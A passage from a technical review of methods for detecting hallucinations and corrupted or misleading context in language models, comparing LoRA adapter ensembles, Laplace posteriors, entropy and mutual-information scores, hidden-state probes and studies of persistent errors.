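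A simpler method is to measure the perplexity of the question before the model answers it. *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level* (2025) found that typing errors raised the perplexity of questions, while rewording by a language model lowered it, even though some of the rewordings were meant to make the question ambiguous. A filter based on the question's perplexity would therefore reject a misspelled question that the model could probably still answer, and accept a fluent one with no clear answer.

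## Disagreement among several fine-tuned versions of a model

Ensemble disagreement is the amount by which the probabilities differ when researchers give several versions of a model the same prompt. It helps them judge whether a slightly different model would have given the same answer, which a single predictive distribution cannot show. If one model gives "George" a probability of 0.92, the evidence may be so clear that any similar model would agree, or the figure may be an accident of how that model was trained. Researchers expect the versions to agree when the prompt or the training data settles the answer, and to differ when neither does.

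### Adapters

Training and storing five full copies of a model with eight billion weights is expensive. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) avoids most of the cost by freezing the original weights and training a small addition to them. For a weight matrix W₀, the new matrix is

W = W₀ + (α/*r*) BA

where B and A are the trained matrices and α is a fixed scaling factor. If W₀ has *m* rows and *n* columns, B is *m* × *r* and A is *r* × *n*, with the rank *r* kept small. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 8, B and A together have 65,536, or 0.4% as many.

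The trained B and A matrices from across the network make up an adapter. A program can load the base model once and swap adapters in and out to get different versions of the model. A usually starts with random values and B starts at zero, so an untrained adapter changes nothing. Adapters trained on the same data can end up with different weights because their A matrices start from different random values.

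Manchingal and colleagues use five adapters for each model, and training each one takes about an hour on one GPU. Sharing the base model saves memory, but the prompt still has to be processed separately with each adapter. They estimate that a pass with an adapter takes about 1.1 times as much computation as a pass through the base model alone, so five adapters take about 5.5 times as much.

### Averaging and comparing the versions

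Suppose there are M versions, and version *m* gives token *v* the probability pₘ(*v*). The simplest way to combine them is to take the average:

p̄(*v*) = (1/M) Σₘ pₘ(*v*)

Three common scores start from this average:

- Entropy of the average: H(p̄)
- Mutual information: H(p̄) − (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ)
- Variance: (1/M) Σₘ Σᵥ (pₘ(*v*) − p̄(*v*))²

The entropy of the versions' averaged distribution is the predictive entropy of the ensemble. Mutual information subtracts the average entropy of the individual versions, which leaves only the part that comes from differences between them. It is zero when all the versions have the same distribution, and it can't exceed ln M, where M is the number of versions. Variance also measures differences between versions, but because it squares them, it gives little weight to tokens to which every version assigns a low probability.

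If five versions are each certain of a different answer, their average prediction gives each answer a probability of 0.2. The average is the same if all five versions spread their probability evenly over those answers.

| | Each version certain of a different answer | Every version spread evenly over all five |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the average | ln 5 ≈ 1.61 | ln 5 ≈ 1.61 |
| Average entropy of the versions | 0 | ln 5 ≈ 1.61 |
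| Mutual information | ln 5 ≈ 1.61 | 0 |
| Variance | 0.8 | 0 |

Answers sampled from the versions' average distribution would have the same semantic entropy in both cases. Mutual information and variance differ between the cases because they are computed from each version's own distribution.

Researchers often use mutual information to measure uncertainty from missing knowledge, and the average entropy of the versions to measure uncertainty from ambiguity. This works only if versions that lack the relevant knowledge make different predictions. If none of the five versions has learned who wrote an obscure Victorian novel, and each spreads its probability evenly over the same five novelists, the mutual information is still zero.

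### An early test on hallucinations

Arteaga, Schön and Pielawski (2024), in *Hallucination Detection in LLMs*, used both parts of the entropy to look for hallucinations. They say earlier researchers had used ensembles of LoRA adapters to estimate uncertainty, but not specifically to detect hallucinations. Using Mistral-7B, they compared three ways of getting four sets of predictions: four answers sampled from a single model, an ensemble of four adapters, and BatchEnsemble. In BatchEnsemble, the versions share one fine-tuned weight matrix, and each version multiplies it, entry by entry, by its own matrix of the same size. These matrices take little memory because each is the product of two vectors. They then trained ordinary classifiers to recognise hallucinations from the uncertainty scores.

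To test faithfulness, they used questions from SQuAD 2.0 whose passages don't contain the answer. They told the models to reply "I don't know" to these and counted any other reply as a hallucination. They first trained the models only on answerable questions, and the models hallucinated on every test question. They then made a third of the training questions unanswerable. To test for factual errors, they used MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions from many subjects. Finally, they again trained the models only on answerable questions and gave them unanswerable ones, to see whether the scores still worked on a kind of question missing from training.

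| Share of answers classified correctly | Faithfulness | Factual errors | Question type missing from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchEnsemble | 97.8% | 68.0% | 62.4% |
| Four adapters | 92.5% | 73.9% | 63.3% |
| Four samples from one model | 92.1% | 69.6% | 62.2% |

On faithfulness, the four adapters did little better than four samples from one model. They had the best result on factual errors, but their answers were much less accurate. They got 44.6% of the MMLU questions right, compared with 56.3% for a single fine-tuned model, and their exact-match score on SQuAD was 68.4%, compared with 85.1%. Arteaga and colleagues suggest that a strong penalty on the size of the adapter weights made the adapters more varied but also less accurate.

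These figures are classification accuracies, not AUROCs, so they depend on how common errors are. The adapters got about 55% of the MMLU questions wrong, so a classifier that labeled every answer a hallucination would score about 55%. All three methods did similarly poorly on the final test. Of the three tests, it is also the closest to deployment with degraded inputs, where training is unlikely to cover every way the passages might fail.

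Arteaga and colleagues also give an example of the signal changing within an answer. When the passage didn't contain the answer, BatchEnsemble hallucinated the name "Park Skaryszewski". The entropy was 2.02 bits at the first token but zero from the fourth token on. The start of the name made the rest predictable, so averaging the entropy over the whole answer would have hidden most of the signal.

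### Sampling versions from a Laplace posterior

Several versions can also come from a single trained adapter. A Laplace posterior treats the adapter's final weights as the centre of a bell-shaped distribution over possible weights, and each random draw from it gives a new version. The distribution is

N(θ*, (H + λI)⁻¹)

where θ* is the vector of trained weights, H (here a matrix, not an entropy) measures how sharply the training loss curves upwards as the weights move away from θ*, and I is the identity matrix. The prior precision, λ, limits how far the draws can stray. If changing a weight would quickly make the model fit its training data worse, the draws keep that weight close to its trained value. If changing it makes little difference, they let it vary more.

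The full matrix H is too large to compute for a language model. A diagonal approximation treats every weight as independent, while KFAC builds each layer's curvature from two smaller matrices, which preserves some of the relationships between weights. Manchingal and colleagues tested both approximations and, in the first version of their paper, drew twenty models from each posterior. These models all lie around the same trained adapter, whereas five separately trained adapters can end up further apart.

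The posteriors did badly in the first version. On CoQA with Llama, the KFAC posterior detected corruption with an AUROC of 0.619, slightly below the base model's 0.637 and far below the 0.857 from the adapter ensemble's mutual information. On TriviaQA with Llama, both posteriors were close to chance, at 0.523 and 0.519. Manchingal and colleagues said mutual information did poorly on the Qwen posterior because it averages away the disagreement among the draws.

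The later version reports that the earlier posterior settings destroyed the adapter. This can happen when draws from the posterior are too far from the trained weights. One experiment in the first version used a prior precision of 1,000, which gives a weight that the training data barely constrains a standard deviation of 1/√1,000, or about 0.032. If that weight's trained value was 0.01, the noise would be about three times as large.

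The first version's own figures showed signs of a problem. The KFAC posterior got 78.9% of the clean OpenBookQA questions right, while the other methods got at least 90%. Its average entropy across the datasets fell from 1.64 on clean prompts to 1.27 on corrupted ones, while every other method's entropy rose.

The corrected posteriors do much better. On TriviaQA with Llama, both score above 0.844, an improvement of more than 0.32. The first version's results are therefore not evidence that five separate adapters are better than one adapter with a posterior around it.

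### Corruption detection with five adapters

These are the later version's AUROCs for telling corrupted prompts from clean ones. The single model is the base model without fine-tuning.

| Dataset and model | Single model, entropy | Five adapters, entropy of the average | Five adapters, mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA, Gemma | 0.739 | 0.830 | 0.854 |
| CoQA, Llama | 0.669 | 0.837 | 0.863 |
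| CoQA, Qwen | 0.557 | 0.797 | 0.786 |
| TriviaQA, Gemma | 0.568 | 0.683 | 0.723 |
| TriviaQA, Llama | 0.717 | 0.817 | 0.824 |
| TriviaQA, Qwen | 0.528 | 0.749 | 0.836 |
| OpenBookQA, Gemma | 0.538 | 0.766 | 0.767 |

The five adapters beat the single model in every row, by 9 to 31 points. The improvement is largest for Qwen, whose own entropy was barely better than chance on both datasets. Mutual information usually does slightly better than the entropy of the average, though the difference is almost nine points for Qwen on TriviaQA.

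On TriviaQA, all the ensemble scores, like the entropy of the single Llama model, are well above the roughly 0.60 that an ideal error detector could reach. A quiz assistant that refused to answer whenever its adapters disagreed would therefore withhold many correct answers.

### How much of the gain comes from fine-tuning

Manchingal and colleagues fine-tuned the adapters on intact examples of each task, but they didn't fine-tune the single model used for comparison. The gain could therefore come from the disagreement between adapters or from training on prompts in which the passage contains the answer.

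A posterior built around one adapter helps separate these explanations because it includes the fine-tuning but not the separate training runs. The results for Gemma differ sharply between datasets.

| Gemma | Base model | Posterior around one adapter | Five adapters, entropy | Five adapters, mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 0.739 | 0.827 | 0.830 | 0.854 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.538 | 0.642 | 0.766 | 0.767 |

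On CoQA, one adapter with a posterior does almost as well as the entropy of five adapters and nearly three points worse than their mutual information, a gap that could easily be chance with 250 prompts of each kind. On OpenBookQA, it gives less than half of the improvement, and the remaining gap of more than 12 points is too large to dismiss as chance.

On TriviaQA, both posteriors beat the five adapters with Llama, but with Qwen both score below 0.791, which puts them at least four points behind the five adapters' mutual information.

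Two results from the first version also suggest that fine-tuning matters a good deal. On CoQA with Qwen, Manchingal and colleagues varied the number of adapters and measured an entropy based on the lowest and highest probability that any adapter gave each token. The base model's entropy had an AUROC of 0.551. The adapters' entropy scored 0.799 with two adapters and changed little with three (0.801) or five (0.791).

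The first version's averages over all the datasets also show that most of the ensemble's entropy came from the spread within each adapter's own distribution rather than from disagreement between adapters. The entropy of the adapters' averaged distribution was 1.75 on clean prompts and 2.59 on corrupted ones, and the mutual information was 0.43, which is no more than about a quarter of the entropy.

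The posterior is an imperfect control because its draws can also disagree. Some of its gain on CoQA may come from that disagreement and not from fine-tuning. A cleaner control would be the ordinary entropy of one fine-tuned adapter, with no random draws. If that entropy scored close to 0.83 on CoQA, there would be little reason to use five adapters on that dataset.

An adapter can also detect corruption well while giving poor probabilities. The two Llama posteriors' uncertainty rankings separated corrupted prompts from clean ones, but their calibration errors on intact TriviaQA prompts were about 44%, compared with 7.5% for the base model. Both posteriors must have been badly underconfident on many questions. Each got 89% of its answers right on the 80% of questions with the lowest uncertainty, so its overall accuracy was at least 71%, and overconfidence alone could have produced a calibration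 error of at most 29%.

### Different seeds, different recipes and capital letters

Adapters can differ by chance or by design. In the first version of their paper, Manchingal and colleagues describe five adapters that differ only in their random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. In the later version, the adapters also differ in their training recipe, which is what the experimenter chooses, such as the learning rate, the rank or the training examples.

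Disagreement is easier to interpret between adapters that differ only in their random seed than between adapters trained with different recipes. Because the seed-only adapters share the same data and training method, only chance can explain their differences. However, they may be so similar that they make the same mistakes. Different recipes can produce more varied adapters, but they can also create disagreement unrelated to the evidence. For example, an undertrained adapter might spread its probability more widely than the others on every prompt, clean or corrupted.

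Manchingal and colleagues did not train a seed-only ensemble for the later version of the paper, so there is no direct comparison. A rough comparison is possible on CoQA, because accuracy on clean and corrupted prompts was similar in both versions.

| CoQA | Entropy, seeds only | Entropy, different recipes | Mutual information, seeds only | Mutual information, different recipes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
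| Gemma | 0.840 | 0.830 | 0.831 | 0.854 |
| Llama | 0.808 | 0.837 | 0.857 | 0.863 |
| Qwen | 0.778 | 0.797 | 0.763 | 0.786 |

The scores with different recipes were slightly higher in five of the six comparisons, but never by more than three points. The base models' scores also rose by one to three points, even though they have no adapters for the recipes to change. The change in recipes therefore made no clear difference on CoQA.

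Adapters can also disagree because they write the same answer differently. In the CoQA example about Diwali, whose reference answer is "special holiday meals", three of the five Llama adapters put most of their probability on "special" as the first token, while the other two gave a higher probability to "Special". The probability of the lower-case token ranged from 0.029 to 0.938. The adapters therefore disagree sharply on the first token, although all of them are beginning the same answer.

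A simplified version shows how much this can add to the score. Suppose three adapters give "special" 0.9 and "Special" 0.1, and the other two give the reverse. The average is 0.58 and 0.42, with an entropy of 0.68. Each adapter's own entropy is 0.33, which leaves a mutual information of 0.36. The score would be the same if the adapters were split the same way between "George" and "Elizabeth" as the author of *Middlemarch*. If "special" and "Special" counted as one answer, the mutual information would be zero.

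A difference in capitalization can therefore be mistaken for a sign that the model doesn't know the answer. This hurts corruption detection most when it raises the uncertainty score on clean prompts, because those prompts then look more like corrupted ones. TriviaQA may be affected, since Manchingal and colleagues note that their adapters format answers differently when the passage is present. Multiple-choice questions largely avoid the problem because every answer is one letter. This could be one reason separate adapters helped on OpenBookQA, where most of their disagreement should be about which option is right.

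### Errors that all the versions share

All the adapters modify the same base model, so they share much of its knowledge and many of its gaps in knowledge. Mutual information measures disagreement among the adapters, so it does not detect the gaps they share.

The later version's results on TriviaQA without a passage fit this explanation. Manchingal and colleagues ranked the same answers by the entropy of the average and by mutual information, then measured accuracy on the 80% of questions with the lowest scores. With Llama, accuracy was 85.0% using entropy and 79.5% using mutual information, and with Qwen it was 66.0% and 59.5%. Many wrong answers in a closed-book test should come from ignorance, which mutual information is meant to detect, but the entropy of the average was better at finding them. The gaps are only 11 and 13 answers out of 200, so they're suggestive but not conclusive.

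The adapters can also all confidently make the same error, and then no score based on their probabilities will reveal it. Suppose all five are given the altered encyclopedia paragraph and assign "Elizabeth" a probability of 0.99 and "George" 0.01. The entropy of the average is 0.06, and the mutual information and variance are both zero. Manchingal and colleagues acknowledge that "no rule defined on the ensemble can detect a failure the whole ensemble shares", and give the example of a poisoned passage that misleads every adapter in the same way.

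Their CoQA results probably include some cases where the adapters agreed on a wrong answer. They applied a rule that gives an answer only when the five adapters agree firmly enough on its meaning. Under this rule, the three models together answered 37 of the 750 corrupted prompts, and about 26 of those answers were marked wrong. On intact prompts, 91 to 96% of the answers were right. Some of the 26 may have been faithful to the replacement passage, or correct but worded differently from the reference, but the rest are shared errors.

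More adapters on the same base model would probably repeat many of these errors. Models with different bases are more likely to expose them. In *Uncertainty-Aware Fusion*, Dey, Merugu and Kaveri (2025) found that each of five such models detected some hallucinations that the others missed.

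## When false context makes the model more confident

An irrelevant passage gives the model no evidence for an answer, so its probability often spreads over several guesses. A misleading passage supports a false answer, like the altered *Middlemarch* paragraph that names Elizabeth Gaskell as the author. If the model copies the false answer, entropy and disagreement can stay low.

### Questions that went from right to wrong

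Zhou and colleagues measured this effect on Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma3-12B and Fanar1-9b, a model designed mainly for Arabic. They compared answers given without context, with the correct passage and with a misleading one. For the misleading condition, GPT-4.1 mini wrote false context for their 3,000 questions from HotpotQA and Natural Questions. Each model answered every question 15 times in each condition, with some randomness, and GPT-4.1 mini also marked the answers. A question counted as mostly right if at least 10 of the 15 answers were correct (more than 60%) and mostly wrong if at most 5 were (fewer than 40%).

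The share of correct answers per question clustered near 100% with the correct passage and near zero with the misleading one, and was more spread out without context. A share near zero doesn't prove that the model was confident, because 15 different wrong answers would give the same share as one wrong answer repeated 15 times.

To measure confidence, Zhou and colleagues treated logits as amounts of evidence, an idea from a method called evidential deep learning. For each token of an answer, they took the K largest logits, a₁ to a_K, with sum a₀, and computed an aleatoric score (AU) and an epistemic score (EU):

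AU = −Σ (aₖ/a₀) (ψ(aₖ + 1) − ψ(a₀ + 1))

EU = K / Σ (aₖ + 1)

Here ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers. AU is high when the logits are similar in size, and EU is high when they are all small.

Suppose K is 2 and the logits are 20 and 10. EU is 2/(21 + 11), or 0.063, and AU is 0.62. If both logits rise by 20, EU falls to 0.028 and AU rises slightly to 0.68. The gap between the logits is the same, so the leading token's probability stays at 0.99995. EU can fall by more than half, then, without any change in the model's probabilities. Training doesn't determine the overall level of the logits, because adding the same amount to all of them leaves the training loss unchanged. EU may still track the amount of evidence in practice, but the formula doesn't guarantee it.

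Zhou and colleagues then followed the questions that a model got mostly right without context and mostly wrong with a misleading passage. For each answer, they averaged the ten lowest EU scores among its tokens. A useful warning signal would have risen when the passage was added, but the scores for Qwen and Gemma became lower and more tightly bunched, with the largest shift in Gemma. Fanar's scores also bunched together, although their average moved only a little. A fourth model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, had fairly stable scores on Natural Questions, which Zhou and colleagues take as a sign of better calibration. But a score that stays level while the answers go from right to wrong doesn't help detect the errors either.

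EU also fell on questions the model mostly got wrong without context but mostly got right with the correct passage. So EU seems to fall whenever a passage supplies an answer, whether or not the answer is true.

The experiment has some weaknesses as a measure of confidence. Zhou and colleagues present the shifts as density curves, without an AUROC or average EU values. The prompts also differed in more than the passage. The researchers asked only for a concise answer when they gave no context, but when they gave context, they told the model to use only the sources, cite them, and say it didn't know if they were insufficient. Citations make an answer longer, and the ten lowest scores in a longer answer tend to be lower. Comparing correct and misleading passages on the same questions would avoid this problem, because both conditions used the same prompt.

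The paper is also unclear about how the misleading passages were made. The main text describes rewriting the original passages, but the prompt in the appendix contains only the question and its correct answer, with an instruction to write a short made-up context. A model can probably copy a false answer more easily from a short text that states it plainly than from a full encyclopedia paragraph with one altered fact.

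A model told to use only its sources is following instructions when it repeats their mistakes, but models also copy false claims when the prompt warns against it. *When Context Misleads* (2026) reports tests in which the prompt told models to put the correct answer first and be sceptical of the context. Qwen2.5-14B correctly answered 91.5% of the questions in the NQ-Swap question set without context, but only 42.0% with misleading context. On another set, CounterFact, its accuracy fell from 92.8% to 36.0%.

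### Misleading passages from an ordinary search

Passages written to deceive a model may be more persuasive than the misleading passages that a search system retrieves. *LODESTAR* (Hsu, Ko and colleagues, 2026) studied passages retrieved from Wikipedia for 5,008 questions from five datasets. Llama-3.1-8B answered each question ten times, using a different passage each time. A passage counted as misleading only if two other language models agreed that it was.

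Misleading passages made up 20.3% of the top ten results with one search system and 35.0% with another that used a stronger retriever and a second model to rerank the results. Better search finds passages closer to the topic, and some of those contain a plausible wrong answer.

The entropy of the first answer token averaged 1.22 with misleading passages and 1.33 with all the others, so high entropy is a poor way to spot misleading passages. The result doesn't show that false passages generally produce lower entropy than true ones, because the gap is small and the other passages include irrelevant ones as well as ones that support the right answer.

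Hsu and colleagues also tested a rule that keeps whichever of the ten answers has the lowest entropy. The rule chose an answer from a misleading passage 30.3% of the time, slightly more often than the 28.9% expected from a random choice. In one example, the answer had an entropy of 0.0013 with a misleading passage and 0.0021 with a supporting one, so the rule picked the wrong answer.

Even so, the rule gave better answers than using the top search result. It raised the average F1 score, which measures word overlap with the reference answer, from 0.477 to 0.515. A likely reason is that low entropy helps to avoid passages that contain no answer, though not those that contain a false one.

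Hsu and colleagues then trained a short, fixed piece of text to insert between the passage and the question. They rewarded wordings that raised entropy on misleading passages relative to supporting ones. In the example above, the inserted text raised the entropy to 0.0121 for the misleading passage and 0.0039 for the supporting one, which reversed their order. Across all the questions, the rule still chose a misleading passage 26.0% of the time, though this was better than chance.

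*When Evidence Conflicts* (2026) tested how contradictory documents affect models' certainty on biomedical questions. Adding a false document to a true one reliably made models less certain, especially when the false document came first. But when the prompt already contained the false document, adding a true one before it made four models more certain, even though the prompt now contradicted itself. The paper suggests that uncertainty often depends on which document has the most influence on the answer, not on the contradiction itself. With a single false passage, the model has no second document to compare it with, so the only conflict is with what it learned in training.

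### A probe on the model's hidden states

Zhou and colleagues also looked for signs of error inside the model. As a model processes text, each layer represents each token as a list of numbers called a hidden state. Zhou and colleagues trained a probe, a small classifier, on these numbers to predict whether an answer is correct. The probe was a logistic regression, trained on 70% of the labelled data and tested on the other 30%.

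They compared probes with three direct scores. The first is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. The second, P(True), comes from asking the model whether its answer is correct. The third, LogTokU, multiplies AU by EU and averages the result over the least reliable tokens. The table shows each method's AUROC for detecting errors, averaged over Fanar, Qwen and Gemma.

| Method | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | Math |
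|---|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability | 0.578 | 0.785 | 0.692 |
| P(True) | 0.555 | 0.680 | 0.693 |
| LogTokU | 0.557 | 0.689 | 0.674 |
| Probe on the answer's key tokens | 0.732 | 0.787 | 0.742 |
| Probe on the last token | 0.743 | 0.787 | 0.776 |
| Probe on one token chosen by EU | 0.718 | 0.752 | 0.703 |
| Probe on an average of several tokens | 0.743 | 0.790 | 0.773 |

The probes had their largest advantage on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The direct scores did little better than chance there, while the best probes reached 0.743. On TriviaQA, the best probe was only half a point ahead of average log-probability, which needs no training.

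Zhou and colleagues recommend the probe that averages several tokens, chosen with the help of EU. They tried several ways of choosing the tokens and reported the best one. The probe on the last token involved no such choice and had the same overall average, 0.768. The benefit therefore seems to come from reading the hidden states rather than from using uncertainty to select tokens.

The comparison favours the probes somewhat, because they were trained on labelled answers to the same kind of questions and the direct scores weren't. More importantly, Zhou and colleagues didn't test the probes on misleading passages. The paper shows that false context can make uncertainty scores fail and that hidden states help to detect errors on ordinary questions, but it doesn't show that hidden states help to detect errors copied from false context. A probe trained on questions without passages might learn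 which topics the model often gets wrong, which would be little help when a passage misleads the model on a question it would otherwise answer correctly.

### Errors that repeat

Models can also make confident errors when the input contains no false passage. Wang and colleagues, whose detector relies on uncertainty, acknowledge that a model can hallucinate with low uncertainty when its stored knowledge is wrong or outdated. The model tends to repeat such errors when a user asks again.

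Researchers have tested this by repeating or varying the prompt. *The Detectability Gap* (Darshan, A and colleagues, 2026) sampled three answers to the same prompt. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026) kept the question but shuffled the answer options or the worked examples, or paraphrased the text. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) changed the wording, the instructions and the sampling settings. Each paper uses different names for its results.

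| Paper | Category | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| Darshan and colleagues | Ghost | No sample is right, and more than half give the same answer |
| Darshan and colleagues | Flickering | No sample is right, and no answer has a majority |
| Ganesh and colleagues | Prompt-agnostic error | The answer is wrong and stays mostly the same across prompts |
| Ganesh and colleagues | Randomness | The answer often changes with the prompt, even if it was right at first |
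| Kim and colleagues | Semantic illusion | The original answer is wrong, but some version of the prompt gets a right one |
| Kim and colleagues | Confabulation | Every version gets a wrong answer stated without doubt |
| Kim and colleagues | Expressed uncertainty | No version gets a right answer, but at least one gets a reply that expresses doubt |

"Confabulation" is a particularly confusing term. Kim and colleagues use it for persistent errors, but Ganesh and colleagues note that other researchers use it for random guesses. Zhou and colleagues use it more broadly than either of these senses.

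#### Ghost and Flickering errors

Darshan and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and two diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, which produce text by filling in masked tokens over many steps. In one Ghost error, a model was asked which sport Masahito Noto plays and answered "baseball" three times, although the right answer was football. In a Flickering error, a model was asked who composed *The Mission* and answered "various", "James Horner" and "The Doors", when the composer was Ennio Morricone.

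Each prompt's score was how much its three answers disagreed. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the AUROC for separating errors from correct answers with this score was 0.34 to 0.55 for Ghost errors and 0.80 to 0.96 for Flickering errors. The TriviaQA results show how this affects a detector's overall AUROC. The last column is the average of the two AUROCs, weighted by how common each kind of error was.

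| Model | Ghosts as a share of errors | Ghost AUROC | Flickering AUROC | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 77% | 0.506 | 0.963 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77% | 0.515 | 0.948 | 0.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67% | 0.546 | 0.927 | 0.67 |
| Dream | 30% | 0.511 | 0.881 | 0.77 |

Disagreement appears to work best on Dream mainly because Dream makes fewer Ghost errors. On the other models, disagreement detects Flickering errors better and other kinds of error about as well.

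Darshan and colleagues warn that the gap is partly circular, because they use agreement both to sort the errors and to score them. In a Flickering error, all three answers differ, so every pair disagrees and the error gets the highest possible score. No correct answer can score higher, so a high AUROC for these errors is almost guaranteed.

To reduce this problem, they kept the two groups but switched to scores that don't use the original grouping calculation. One score measured differences in the words of the full responses, and the other used embeddings. Flickering errors were still easier to detect in all 12 combinations, but the gap shrank from 0.35–0.46 to 0.13–0.29 with the word score and 0.08–0.26 with the embedding score. Both scores still measure variation between samples, so they are not fully independent of the grouping.

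A stricter test used only information from a single run of a diffusion model, such as how early it settled on the answer's tokens and how confidently. The AUROC for Ghost errors rose to between 0.60 and 0.79. So an error that repeats across samples can still be partly detectable from how the model generated it.

#### Consistency and correctness

Ganesh and colleagues tested 16 models on multiple-choice questions. For each question, they calculated the probability that two randomly chosen versions of the prompt would lead to the same answer, and called the question prompt-agnostic if this was at least 80%.

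Models with similar accuracy can differ greatly in how consistently they answer. On Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, Llama2-13B-Chat and Llama3-8B-Instruct both scored about 35%, but reordering the options changed the Llama 2 model's answer at least once on 61% of the questions and the Llama 3 model's on 31%. One question asked about treatment for a pregnant woman with suspected Lyme disease. Llama3-8B changed its answer when the options moved, while Llama3-8B-Instruct kept choosing tetracycline, which has known risks in pregnancy. A user who tried several prompts would notice that Llama3-8B was unreliable, but might trust Llama3-8B-Instruct more.

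They then applied four detectors, based on perplexity, entropy, changes in embeddings and agreement between samples. For each of the 16 models, they averaged a detector's scores separately for right and wrong answers and tested whether the two averages differed systematically. They repeated the test for consistent and inconsistent answers. This is how many of the four detectors showed a difference at the 5% significance level.

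| Benchmark | Right against wrong | Consistent against inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Wiki-FACTOR | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Med-HALT | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

Ganesh and colleagues conclude that the detectors track consistency, not correctness. The TruthfulQA results support this well, since most errors there persist across prompts. But on the other two benchmarks, the detectors usually also distinguished right answers from wrong ones. A p-value doesn't measure how well a detector ranks individual answers, and they acknowledge that averaging may hide some of a detector's predictive power. A more cautious reading is that these scores mainly measure consistency, and detect errors to the extent that a model's errors are inconsistent.

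Adding a search system made some persistent errors inconsistent, because different wordings of a question retrieved different documents. Rewording the question and searching again might therefore expose a misleading passage by finding another that disagrees with it, whereas sampling again with the same passage will probably repeat the false answer.

#### Errors and expressions of doubt

Kim and colleagues tested seven uncertainty-based detectors on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B, using questions without passages. The detectors saw only the original question. The researchers labelled each error separately by trying up to 30 paraphrases with different instructions and sampling settings. They did this once with ordinary instructions and once with an added instruction inviting the model to say "I don't know". The table shows the average share of each kind of error that the detectors missed.

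| Kind of error | Ordinary instructions | "I don't know" invited |
|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | 34.2% | 50.4% |
| Semantic illusion | 35.6% | 35.9% |
| Expressed uncertainty | 22.9% | 30.8% |

The detectors missed expressed uncertainty least often. They more easily found questions on which the model would express doubt in at least one version of the prompt. This does not show that they detect a lack of knowledge better than confabulation, because confabulation is the category that Kim and colleagues associate with missing or inaccessible knowledge.

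When invited to say "I don't know", the model expressed uncertainty in most cases where it had previously confabulated. Confabulations fell from 36% to 4% of errors, and the detectors missed about half of those that remained. Results varied widely between detectors, with standard deviations of 21 to 34 percentage points, so the exact gaps between the averages are not very reliable.

Inviting a model to say it doesn't know may do less to expose errors caused by misleading passages. Zhou and colleagues' prompt already told models to say they didn't know when the sources were insufficient, but a false passage that states an answer appears sufficient.

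Such errors don't fit neatly into Kim and colleagues' categories. If a model knows that George Eliot wrote *Middlemarch* but copies "Elizabeth Gaskell" from the passage, rewording the question may never produce the right answer. By that test, the error is a confabulation, even though the model knows the answer and would give it if the passage were removed.

Detectors that read internal states did better on confabulations than those that relied on the wording of the answer. This agrees with the results for probes and diffusion models, so hidden states are a reasonable place to look for errors caused by false context. But neither Kim and colleagues nor Darshan and colleagues included misleading passages in their tests.

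### Would several versions of the model disagree?

Swapping in the wrong passage can make fine-tuned versions of a model (adapters) disagree. Manchingal and colleagues explain that the adapters then spread their probability over many possible answers. A misleading passage that names Elizabeth Gaskell could instead concentrate it on that one answer, but their tests don't show whether this happens, because none of them deliberately supplied a plausible false answer. As of October 2026, there appears to be no published test of adapter ensembles on misleading passages.

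Adapter ensembles may struggle because the adapters share a base model and all receive the same false claim. Their training may also encourage copying from the passage, since the passages in their training examples usually contained the right answer.

In the later version of their paper, Manchingal and colleagues keep the full range of the adapters' probabilities instead of averaging them. An answer's lower probability is the smallest that any adapter gives it, and its upper probability is the largest. Keeping the range helps only if the adapters differ. If all five give "Elizabeth" a probability of 0.98 and "George" 0.02, the range for each name is a single value. If one adapter is less affected by the passage and gives 0.55 and 0.45 instead, the range for "Elizabeth" is 0.55 to 0.98.

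| | All five agree | One adapter is less sure |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 0 | 0.12 |
| Lower probability of "Elizabeth" | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Upper probability of "George" | 0.02 | 0.45 |

Manchingal and colleagues' rule gives a single answer when that answer's lower probability is higher than the upper probability of every alternative, so it would give "Elizabeth" in both cases. With two possible answers, the rule fails to give a single answer only if at least one adapter assigns "George" at least as much probability as "Elizabeth". They also use one minus the lower probability as an uncertainty score, which is more sensitive here, rising from 0.02 to 0.45 because of a single adapter. It is unknown whether real adapters differ this much when given a false passage.

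Adapters can agree for reasons unrelated to truth. When Manchingal and colleagues gave harmful requests to Gemma's adapters, the leading first token had an average lower probability of 0.93, compared with 0.32 for harmless requests. Safety training had taught the base model to refuse, so the adapters began their refusals in the same way. A false passage might similarly make the adapters agree on a wrong name.

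*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) describes a related limit in general terms, dividing the loss caused by missed information into parts accessible and inaccessible to an ensemble.

Models built on different base models share fewer errors. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that when Qwen2.5-14B consistently gave the same wrong answer to a question, Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error in only 9.6% of cases. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that among the 5% of answers with the lowest uncertainty by a single model's measure, models still disagreed more on the wrong answers than on the right ones.

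This advantage may disappear when the models are given a misleading passage. Errors from training differ between models partly because the models learned different things, but a false passage gives them all the same wrong answer. The 9.6% figure could be much higher if a passage given to both models named Elizabeth Gaskell as the author of *Middlemarch*.

A second model could instead judge the answer without seeing the passage. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) uses a second model to measure how improbable the first model's answer is. A second model that has learned about the novel should give "Elizabeth Gaskell" a low probability. But it might give a true answer an equally low probability if the passage contained news from after its training. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) found a similar problem when comparing a model's answers with and without context.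 The difference rose when the context was wrong, but it didn't show whether the error was in the context or the model's memory.

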